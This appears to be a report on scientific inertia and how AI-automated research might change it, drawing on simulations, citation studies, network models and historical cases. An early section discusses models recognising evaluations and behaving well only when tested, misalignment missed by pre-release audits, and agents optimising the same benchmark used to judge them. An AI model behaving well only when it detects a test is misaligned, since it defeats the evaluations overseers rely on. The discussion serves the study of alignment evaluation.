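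In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such judgements "fuzzy" tasks because they have no clear criteria for success and competent experts can disagree about them. Writing the code for an experiment is a "crisp" task because people can verify the result. Bowkis and colleagues think repeated testing has corrected scientists' bad judgements well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, developers might act on a wrong conclusion and deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

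More studies may not help much either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research agents share training data and methods, so their errors will tend to coincide. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.2, n studies carry as much information as n/(1 + 0.2(n − 1)) independent ones. A hundred studies and ten thousand studies would each carry about as much information as five independent ones.

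There is some direct evidence that alignment tests miss serious problems. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which should catch a recurrence but may miss a new kind of failure.

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up work on AI capabilities much more than work on alignment. Capability researchers can train against problems with known answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the best published score rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers study properties such as not deceiving people or not seeking power, which are much harder to define and score. They also have to settle conceptual questions, such as what a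 system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

Lermen also argues that models can often detect a test. In tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, probes of its internal activity found signs that it had recognized an evaluation in 29% of transcripts, while its written output mentioned this in about 1%. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass. By contrast, Lermen says, a model cannot fake high performance on a capability test. That is too strong, because a model can score well on problems that leaked into its training data. But writing new programming problems is easier than convincing a capable model that nobody is testing it.

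### Ten failures that researchers can measure

In August 2026 Anthropic released a study that counts against the broadest version of Lermen's argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their scores.

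The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and his co-authors scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and tested the leading ones on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

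Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

Experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because it compares their best methods with average human ones. Anthropic puts the advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. The humans also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method came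 from roughly 150 attempts.

These results show that automation can speed up parts of alignment research. They fit the weak-tests view well because the team picked failures for which tests existed. Chen and colleagues argue that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. But people chose the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. The agents had no reason to check whether a high score on a deception benchmark meant a model would be honest in use.

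Even the check on general abilities had limited power. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed because the samples were too small for the check to reject a method whose score fell by much less than 11 to 13 points. Some of the drops may be noise, but the study cannot rule out a real loss of ability.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damage abilities outside mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. The agents also could not work on failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues accept that alignment may improve more slowly than capability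 for this reason, so they partly agree with Lermen.

They also ran an experiment closer to the task that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. But in this experiment, the agent was trying to improve the same Petri score that was used to judge its work. A misalignment that Petri cannot detect would not have changed the score, so neither the agent nor its supervisors would have had any reason to look further.

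## The view that automation would preserve the inertia

A third view attributes inertia to what a research system rewards and keeps. Journals choose which results to print, universities choose whom to promote, and later researchers build on what was printed. If those choices favour unreliable work, a field can keep gathering support for a flawed paradigm even if its scientists are honest. Having AI agents do the research would not change those choices. The Biologist takes this position, calling the institutional problems of science "upstream of any technology".

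### How careful laboratories lose out

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation to check whether this could happen without anyone cheating. It contains 100 laboratories. Each has a level of *effort* between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes to avoid false positives, and care takes time. In each time step, a laboratory with effort e starts a study with probability

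h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

One in ten new hypotheses is true. A laboratory detects a true one with probability W, its *power* (here a property of one laboratory's methods rather than of a whole field). It wrongly reports an effect for a false one with probability

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e).

Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication earns the laboratory a point. At the end of the time step, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten more and copies the one with the most points. The copy uses the same methods as the original, with an occasional small random change.

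When Smaldino and McElreath let power vary, it rose until laboratories declared every hypothesis true, which no real field would tolerate. So they instead fixed power at 80%, started every laboratory at an effort of 75, and let effort vary. Effort fell and false findings increased. The formulas show why. The table shows what one laboratory would publish, on average, in 1,000 time steps if it tested only new hypotheses.

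| Effort | Studies started | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one, so its methods spread. It also publishes more true findings, because it tests more hypotheses, but only 80 of its 680 papers report true findings and a reader cannot tell which ones they are.

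The simulation shows the direction of selection but gives little information about its speed. A laboratory lasts about 100 time steps, so each run of a million steps covers some 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, or 300,000 years if each laboratory lasted 30 years. Real scientists also copy successful colleagues without waiting for a laboratory to close, and Smaldino and McElreath expect this to make selection faster.

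Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. That figure did not improve over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had published a widely cited warning about low power in 1962. Selection would explain the persistently low power, but so would scientists knowingly running small studies because they are cheap. Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture.

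### What replication did in the model

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model on generous terms. Journals accepted every replication, whatever the result, and the laboratory that ran it earned half a point. The laboratory that had published the original finding gained a tenth of a point if it held up and lost 100 points if it failed. Effort still collapsed, and forcing a quarter or even half of all studies to be replications slowed the decline but did not stop it.

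To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath ran a simpler version of their model with equal numbers of careful and careless laboratories and no copying. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average. But the highest scores belonged to a few careless laboratories that were lucky enough never to have a false finding exposed, and a system that copies its top performers will copy those. They thought this would happen unless other laboratories replicated every published study several times, which they called "an ideal but implausible scenario".

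Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rewrote the simulation from its published description and found that the original program let each laboratory's replication rate change but, because of a coding error, never used the new rate. With the error fixed, replication spread until for a while it made up nearly all research. A careful study of a new hypothesis earned an eighth of a point on average, because most such studies found nothing, while a replication always earned half a point. But the laboratories that spread were doing careless replications, since those took less time. Once effort had fallen far enough, new studies gave positive results more often than not and earned more points than replications, so replication declined.

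The original conclusion held after the correction. The corrected version also suggests that rewarding replications by their number can produce a great many bad ones, which is a further risk for automation.

### What happens when a field publishes more

AI could also slow a field down just by adding papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. For each year in each of their database's 241 subjects, they compared the number of new papers with how citations were distributed.

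One of their measures is the correlation between the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order did not change. The fitted correlation rises from 0.25 when a subject publishes 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers collected 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers also became less likely to displace the work they built on. On a disruption index that builds on Funk and Owen-Smith's, the fitted share of disruptive papers falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 13% at 100,000.

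Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers may make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, which encourages authors to write papers that fit. New ideas may also arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none gets enough to spread through the field.

If AI agents increased a field's output tenfold, from 100,000 papers to a million, the correlation might rise only from 0.74 to about 0.83. This estimate is based on the *Supplementary Information*, where Chu and Evans try to separate the effect of a field's size from that of its age, since older fields also tend to be larger. After they control for the calendar year and for differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of a field's ageing. Extending the raw pattern without these controls would push the correlation close to 1, so the list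 of top papers would hardly ever change. Even the smaller estimate might not be causal, and no field in the data is large enough to test it at a million papers.

Automation might also remove the limit on how much researchers can read. An agent can read every new paper in a subject, so it has less need to rely on famous ones, unless its search tool ranks papers by citations. New ideas would still compete with each other as long as people with limited time decide which to fund.

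A stable list of most-cited papers does not prove that a field is stuck. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has held first place since 1982, and Chu and Evans agree that nobody would call the field stagnant. The paper describes how to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists still cite it because they still use the method.

### Monocultures

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe two kinds of scientific monoculture that could stop a field from looking at some things. A *monoculture of knowing* develops when researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. A *monoculture of knowers* develops when those tools replace people with different training and experience. They told Scientific American that many kinds of minds working on a problem are more likely to spot a false assumption.

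Messeri and Crockett think researchers could come to believe that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones AI can test. This would prolong a flawed paradigm if the evidence against it lay outside what AI can test. For example, some social scientists want to replace human participants with ones simulated by a language model. If the model learned how people behave partly from published psychology, a "replication" on simulated participants might confirm a false finding just because the literature reports it.

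The argument includes no estimate of how large the risk is, although one large study found that AI-assisted research covers nearly 5% fewer topics. Human fields also develop monocultures when a few advisers train most of the students. Agents could make a field more varied, since an operator can assign fifty of them to an unpopular hypothesis without harming anyone's career. Messeri and Crockett reply that better technology alone won't remove the risk, because it comes from how much scientists trust the tools, and scientists may trust more humanlike tools more than they should. That seems right, but it means the risk depends on how laboratories use AI, which they can change. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose using AI in research.

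### Better predictions from a wrong theory

In *Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), two Princeton computer scientists compare current efforts to speed up science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed by the measures they collect. They concede that all the measures are flawed. They rely on Chu and Evans for part of their explanation, so the two works are not independent evidence that more papers slow a field down.

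Machine learning can find patterns that predict well without explaining anything. In their more original argument, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will give other fields their own version of the epicycles that kept the earth-centred system's predictions accurate. Researchers would then have less reason to replace a wrong theory.

Alvin Djajadikerta makes a similar case in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (Asimov Press, 2026). In 1849 the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell steadily with height above the Thames. He took this as evidence that bad air collected on low ground, but the low districts were in fact closer to contaminated river water. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have discovered a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded one. Djajadikerta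 calls the danger "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving within the current theory while scientists lose the ability to ask new kinds of questions. He adds that systems built to run whole research projects often rate their own ideas by agreement with established results or by simulated peer review, and a new paradigm would score badly on both.

Galileo's observations of Venus counted against the earth-centred system, which weakens the astronomical example. Narayanan and Kapoor say that accuracy could not decide between that system and the sun-centred one, and that the sun-centred one won because it was simpler. The Venus observations show that a theory full of epicycles can still fail when somebody makes a new kind of observation.

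The arguments in both essays also apply better to models trained on a fixed dataset than to research agents, which can write down rival theories and ask for more data. An agent that could request one more column in Farr's table, such as the source of each district's water, would have had a way to discover the error. One reader of *Could AI slow science?* objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, whereas the people promising a scientific revolution have much more capable systems in mind.

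More capable systems would still need some way to recognise a better theory. Djajadikerta gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone and could find highly original moves because every game has a result. Physicists comparing Einstein's relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory had no comparable result to judge by at first, since both theories explained the known data about equally well.

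### If checking becomes cheap

The best reply to Smaldino and McElreath is that AI makes their implausible scenario more plausible. In their model, a replication takes time that a laboratory could have spent on a new study. If agents could repeat every computational result several times while using little of that time, careless laboratories would find it much harder to keep avoiding detection by luck. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can find errors, and have developed benchmarks to encourage work on agents that reproduce papers automatically.

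How much this helps depends on the quality of the checks. The worst literature in the table above has 80 true findings and 600 false ones. Keeping only the findings that pass a careful replication, with an effort of 75, would leave 64 true findings and 30 false ones, and a second round would cut the false share to about 3%. With an effort of 1, the first round would leave 64 true findings and 400 false ones, so 86% of the remaining findings would still be false. The calculation assumes that the checks err independently, which is doubtful if they all use the same model.

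People may also have to check the checkers' work. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, describes publishers needing more human effort because rigorous checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck. A failed replication protects a field only if it affects what the field rewards. Later simulations suggest ways to arrange this, including random audits of laboratories and modified funding lotteries.

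### What this view predicts

Under the careers view, automation should speed up correction in subfields with a dominant figure, and under the weak-tests view, it should do so in subfields with cheap, decisive tests. Under the selection view, neither kind of subfield should improve much until people change what they reward. The selection view also implies that as AI adds papers to a field, the list of most-cited work will become more stable, even if nobody dominates the field and its tests are good.

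Djajadikerta suggests running populations of agents under different conditions as controlled experiments on scientific institutions. One such experiment could test this view against the other two. Two groups of identical agents would work on the same easily tested questions. Operators would keep copying the methods that produced the most accepted papers in the first group, and the methods whose findings were most often independently replicated in the second. If selection matters as much as Smaldino and McElreath think, the first group should accumulate false findings much faster. The other two views give no reason to expect a difference, because neither group has careers to protect and both have the same tests.

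## The view that some inertia is useful

A field that dropped every theory at the first contrary result would lose many good ones. Suppose five laboratories independently test a real effect, and each has an 80% chance of detecting it. There is a 67% chance that at least one will miss it, so a field with this rule would discard about two thirds of such effects. If it waited for three failures out of five, it would discard only 6% of them. It would still reject nearly all effects that don't exist, provided each study has only a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. Some of what looks like stubbornness may therefore be a sensible wait for more evidence. It is much harder to say how long a field should wait, and whether everyone in it has to.

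### Kuhn, Popper and Lakatos on holding on

Kuhn thought that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly "will seldom get significant work done". He also thought commitment was useful to critics, because scientists who spend years extending a theory in detail find out where it is in serious trouble. Rowbottom (2011) objects in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science* that Kuhn never explained what counts as serious trouble or how long scientists should put up with it. He adds that nobody has to believe a paradigm to solve its puzzles, since a scientist can work out what would follow if it were true.

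The philosopher Karl Popper argued for most of his career that scientists should try as hard as they can to overthrow their own theories. But in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), he granted that science needs some dogmatism. He wrote that scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never discover "where the real power of our theories lies". Rowbottom points out that dogmatism helps only if the theory is nearly right, which its defenders can't know at the time. Parusniková objects that Popper had no criterion for how much dogmatism is appropriate, and so no way to keep it from spreading.

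Lakatos tried to supply a criterion in the same volume, proposing that a research programme be judged by how it changes over a long period. When its defenders adjust the protective belt, the change should lead to new predictions, at least some of which should come true. Proposing a planet beyond Uranus passed this test when astronomers found Neptune, while proposing one inside Mercury's orbit failed it. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its changes only explained away bad results. He still allowed scientists to keep working on one, since it might recover, provided they were honest about the risk. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that scientists cannot use a standard with no time limit to decide when to abandon a programme.

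### A refutation that was wrong

In 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann reported measurements that seemed to refute Einstein's special theory of relativity, which was then a year old. He had deflected fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields to measure how their mass grew with speed. His results fitted Max Abraham's rival theory better than they fitted the formula shared by Einstein's and Lorentz's theories.

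Lorentz was ready to give up his theory. Einstein admitted that the figures favoured Abraham, but he kept his own theory because it covered many more phenomena. Planck, who was 48 and had little to gain from a young patent clerk's idea, reanalysed the data and concluded that they could not decide between the theories. Alfred Bucherer's measurements in 1908 favoured Einstein and Lorentz, and more precise experiments over the following decade supported the same conclusion.

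Holding on to the theory worked in this case partly because physicists also checked the measurements, and partly because they did not all react the same way. If everyone had shared Lorentz's first reaction, fewer people would have had a reason to measure again.

### Dividing the labour

Kuhn and Popper both asked how a scientist should behave, and expected much the same of every scientist. Rowbottom suggests that some members of a field could attack its theories while others defend them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Kitcher had made a related argument about which theories scientists work on. He imagined that one experiment in 1787 cut the support for the phlogiston theory of burning from 51% to 49%, and that every rational chemist in Europe then switched to Lavoisier's theory. Each chemist would have followed the evidence, but the whole field would now be working on a theory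 with only slightly more support than its rival.

Kitcher thought a field could benefit from members who made the wrong choice by their own standards. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no available force could move a continent, yet the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher argued that geology was better off because he did, even if du Toit was being irrational.

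His simplest model has N chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use either of two methods, and he assumes that at most one of these will work. If n chemists use method i, it succeeds with probability

pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ),

where pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra workers help. The number of chemists who should use the first method is then

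n = [kN + ln(p₁/p₂)] / 2k.

With 100 chemists, k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the chance of finding the structure is 60% if everyone chooses the better method. Under the formula, about 53 would use the better method and 47 the other, which raises the chance to 89.4%.

A prize for getting the answer first would lead many of the 47 to switch without being ordered to. Kitcher assumed that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning. When all 100 chemists use the better method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, while the first to move to the other method would have a 2.9% chance. Chemists keep moving until about 68 are left on the better method. The field's chance of success is then 88.7%, almost as high as under the ideal split. Personal ambition helps the field here by keeping some chemists on the other method, whereas on the careers view it slows a field down.

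The result depends on how a method's output changes with the number of people working on it. If a method needs a critical mass of workers before it produces anything, the first chemist to switch gains nothing, so everyone may stay with their current method. Kitcher noted that a laboratory head can solve this problem by bringing a group of students along. Scientists also have to believe they can win the prize, and outsiders' reluctance to compete with star scientists suggests that they sometimes don't.

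Kitcher also assumed that everybody can recognise a correct answer. When he extended the argument to rival theories, he assumed that any theory which overcomes all its anomalies is true, an assumption he called "very optimistic". In a field with weak tests, a prize could just as easily go to the first person to persuade everyone of something false.

### How sharing results can lose a good theory

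Kitcher's prize-seekers work on a method they think is worse. Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that a field whose members all pursue the method they think is best can also stay divided if they don't see all of each other's results.

In his example, four medical researchers compare an old treatment, whose success rate they know, with a new one that is better. Each works on the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better. Only two of them, C and D, are more than 50% confident that the new treatment is better, so only they test it. Each experiment has a 60% chance of favouring the new treatment if it is better and a 40% chance if it is worse. C and D both get unfavourable results, which happens 16% of the time.

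By Bayes' rule, each unfavourable result a researcher sees multiplies her odds on the new treatment by 0.4/0.6. The table shows what happens if all four share their results, and if they are instead arranged in a ring with C and D on opposite sides, so that neither sees the other's result.

| Researcher | Confidence before | After, everyone shares | After, in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% |
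| B | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

When everyone shares, all four end up below 50% confidence and stop testing the new treatment. Work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so they have lost the better treatment for good. In the ring, D keeps testing. If her next three results are favourable, B's confidence rises to 59% and B starts testing too, which gives C new results to learn from. But the research could still end, because one more unfavourable result would lower D's confidence to 46% and she would stop as well.

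Zollman simulated larger groups using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old option succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds slightly more or slightly less often, and the agents don't know which. They start with random levels of confidence that the new one is better. In each round, every agent tries its preferred option many times, then uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence based on its own results and its neighbours'. A run ends when everyone has chosen the old option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

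Suppose the new option succeeds 50.1% of the time and each agent makes 1,000 trials a round. A fully connected group of ten settles on the better option in about 89% of runs, and a ring of ten in about 97%, but the ring takes much longer. Zollman found the same trade-off when he tested every possible network of up to six agents. With six agents and only one still trying the new option, the fully connected network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody trying it in the next round.

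Stubbornness, like sparse communication, can keep both options under study. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a group can also stay divided long enough if its members start with extreme beliefs. But if those members also see few of each other's results, they never agree.

### The narrow range where this happens

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappeared. With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The fully connected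 group took an average of 20 rounds and the ring 1,977.

Hiding results has a substantial advantage only when the two options are almost equally good, the group is small and each round yields little data. Under those conditions, a run of bad luck can mislead everyone at once if results are shared, but otherwise hiding them only wastes time.

Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that even when the problem is hard, there are better remedies than restricting communication. A field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, or it can include some members who keep exploring both options while everyone still sees all the results. In a related model, Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman found that when agents explored enough on their own, the fully connected group did better than the ring.

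In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a recent survey of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters only for difficult problems. He also reports that in several experiments where people in networks searched for good solutions, limiting what they could see sometimes helped the group. He warns that individuals will tend to explore too little because exploration is a public good: the explorer bears the burden, but everyone benefits.

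The range of conditions is narrow, but it may cover many of the fields relevant to this report. Scientists are more likely to argue for decades about two theories when the evidence barely separates them, and in those cases the model gives some reason to protect a minority. However, nobody has measured whether real fields fall within this range, and Rosenstock and colleagues think this should lower confidence that the effect is common.

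The argument justifies only a few people holding on to an unpopular theory, as du Toit did. If nearly everyone in a field holds on to the flawed theory, the field has also failed to divide its labour.

### What the view predicts for automation

AI agents can often run far more trials than people can. In Zollman's model, collecting more data per round lowers the risk that sharing all results will lead a group to settle on the wrong theory. Agents running cheap, decisive tests should therefore probably share all their results immediately.

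The danger is greater when the agents are copies of one model. Zollman's agents start with independent beliefs, so the chance that all ten begin below 50%, and nobody ever tries the better option, is about one in a thousand. Ten perfect copies would share one starting belief, so the chance would be one in two. Adding a thousand more copies or restricting what they tell each other would not change it. Real agents vary more because their outputs are partly random and their operators can give them different instructions. But *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates.

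Operators can fix this more directly than a university can. Kitcher defined the ideal division of labour by imagining a philosopher-monarch who completely controlled the scientific workforce and judged every theory's merits without error. An operator has something close to that control, and can keep some agents on an unpopular theory without offering a prize. Asaria and colleagues have built a population of agents that includes designated sceptics and risk-takers and shares results at periodic conferences, but they have not yet compared it with other arrangements on equal computing budgets.

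No operator can judge merit as well as the monarch, so somebody still has to decide which minority views deserve agents and for how long. Assigning agents for fixed terms would avoid the permanent deadlock that Zollman found among stubborn agents with few connections. An operator could use Lakatos's standard to help decide on renewals, by checking whether a theory's defenders have predicted anything new since the last review.

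If this view is right, automation could make fields quicker to abandon good theories as well as flawed ones. Good theories would probably be most at risk on questions where the evidence is noisy and the rival theories perform almost equally well. An operator could test for this by giving groups of identical agents a set of hard questions whose known answers the agents have not seen. One group would share every result immediately, another would share at intervals, and a third would share immediately but have some agents assigned to the less popular answer. If the first group dropped correct answers no more often than the other two, there would be little reason to build inertia into automated research.

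## How long discredited paradigms have lasted

The four views imply different predictions about when in a dispute a field will be slow to change. If weak tests cause the delay, most of it should come before strong evidence exists, and specialists should change their minds soon after it appears. If careers cause the delay, specialists should also hold out after strong evidence appears. If selection causes it, papers supporting the paradigm should keep appearing whatever the best evidence shows. If some inertia is useful, fields that waited should often turn out to have had good reasons.

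The table dates five slow cases and two fast ones. Most of the dates are approximate, and a historian could defend others.

| Discredited view | Claim made | Strong contrary evidence | Most specialists changed their minds | Practice changed | What the test took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents stay fixed | Before 1900 (rival theory 1912) | 1956–66 | 1966–68 | By the early 1970s | Decades of ocean surveys |
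| Radical mastectomy saves more lives | 1890s | 1977 | By 1979 | By the early 1980s | A trial with 1,665 women, followed for years |
| Acid causes most ulcers | Dominant by the 1950s | 1988–93 | By 1994 | Late 1990s, incompletely | Trials with about 100 patients, followed for a year or more |
| Candidate genes for depression | 1990s | 2011–19 | 2010s, incompletely | Still incomplete | DNA from thousands of people |
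| Ego depletion | 1998 | 2014–21 | Still divided | Partly | Short sessions with about 2,000 volunteers |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | April–May 1989 | Mid-1989 | By the end of 1989 | Weeks in a well-equipped laboratory |
| LK-99 superconducts | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | Days with a furnace and common chemicals |

### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. Trefil notes that scientists debated Wegener's book widely in Germany, where theoretical geophysicists generally supported him and hard-rock geologists opposed him. This contradicts the popular account, in which geologists ignored him for fifty years because he could not explain what moved the continents.

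Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes the objections to continental drift as varying in quality. Some geologists resented an outsider. Others argued that tidal forces and the earth's spin could not push continents through the ocean floor, and they were right, because continents move together with the sea floor around them. Geologists also thought that former land bridges, rather than drift, explained matching fossils on distant continents.

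American geologists were the most hostile to continental drift. Oreskes (1999) argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, using archives on three continents, that they rejected the theory because it conflicted with their standards of practice, not because it lacked a mechanism. As Pellegrini (2019) summarises her argument, Americans tried to work out the earth's history from evidence they could observe, while Europeans were readier to reason from the laws of physics and chemistry. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, so drift addressed problems they were not working on.

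Historians still disagree about whether it was reasonable to reject Wegener's theory of continental drift. Many think the critical papers at a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists justified the rejection. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this. It also disputes the idea that the symposium turned Americans against Wegener, since they had already discussed drift extensively.

It was reasonable to doubt Wegener's theory until about 1956, though not to call it unscientific. By then British physicists had used the magnetism of old rocks to show that Europe and North America had probably moved apart. Most American geologists remained unconvinced for another decade, which is partly defensible because the method was new and its errors were hard to estimate. Magnetic surveys of the sea floor eventually convinced them, using ships and instruments that nobody had in 1926. After 1966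 most geologists changed their minds within about two years. Arthur Meyerhoff, a petroleum geologist, did not, and in 1971, when he was only in his early forties, he co-wrote a critique of the new theory.

### Radical mastectomy

William Halsted's operation for breast cancer removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He believed that cancer spreads outwards in an orderly way, and that cutting more widely would therefore cure more patients. From the 1940s on, other surgeons reported similar survival after smaller operations, but they had not assigned patients at random, so Halsted's followers could fairly reply that healthier women had received the smaller operations.

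In 1971 Bernard Fisher began a randomised trial to test whether radical mastectomy improved survival. His first results, in 1977, showed no advantage. An expert panel at the National Institutes of Health stopped recommending the operation as the standard treatment in 1979, and American surgeons seldom performed it by the early 1980s. Cushman Haagensen, an eminent breast surgeon, continued to defend it.

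Surgeons responded to the trial fairly quickly. The delay before the trial is harder to excuse, because medical researchers had known how to run randomised trials since the late 1940s. Fisher needed surgeons who were willing to choose the operation at random, and many refused. The careers view and the weak-tests view overlap here, since the people with the most at stake in the operation could prevent a strong test of it.

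### The acid theory of ulcers

Doctors had good reasons to blame acid for peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. People who produced more acid were more likely to get ulcers. Science-Based Medicine reports that drugs that neutralised or suppressed acid healed over 90% of ulcers, while a placebo healed about 30%. But ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking the drugs.

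Researchers had seen bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century. A large American study reported in 1954 found none in 1,180 samples, and *Helicobacter pylori Infection* says that interest in the research then declined. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* traces how the episode became a standard example of science gone wrong, in which researchers followed the worse of two hypotheses for three decades. But a search of papers from the decade before 1954 suggests that ulcer researchers had already largely dropped the bacterial hypothesis. The episode is therefore weaker support for Zollman's argument that a widely shared result can lead researchers to abandon a good theory.

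In 1982 two doctors in Perth, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, examined 100 patients and found spiral bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers of the upper intestine. According to *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard 1997), bacteriologists quickly accepted that a new species lived in the stomach, but gastroenterologists were more resistant. Their Australian society rejected Marshall's submission to its 1983 meeting while accepting 59 of the 67 it received. *Publish or perish* gives the more dramatic popular account, in which nobody believed the two doctors and Marshall had to drink a culture of the bacteria to prove his point. Drinking it gave him an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so it did not settle whether the bacteria caused ulcers.

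In *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, Thagard (1997) calls the mid-1980s evidence that bacteria cause ulcers "meager" and says that even gastroenterologists who were interested in the idea wanted better experiments. In 1988 Marshall and his colleagues reported a randomised trial of 100 patients. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who did not. Critics suggested that the bismuth in the treatment might have healed the ulcers in some way other than by killing the bacteria. In 1993 Austrian researchers added antibiotics without bismuth to an acid-suppressing drug, and ulcers returned in 2% of patients, against 85% of those who took the acid-suppressing drug alone. A National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics in February 1994.

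Specialists took about ten years to accept the claim that bacteria cause ulcers, and producing the evidence took most of that time. In 1995, John Graham was still objecting that nobody had given a healthy person or animal an ulcer by infecting them. Thagard considers this demand too strict, because doctors had long accepted, without such a demonstration, that bacteria cause typhoid fever and leprosy.

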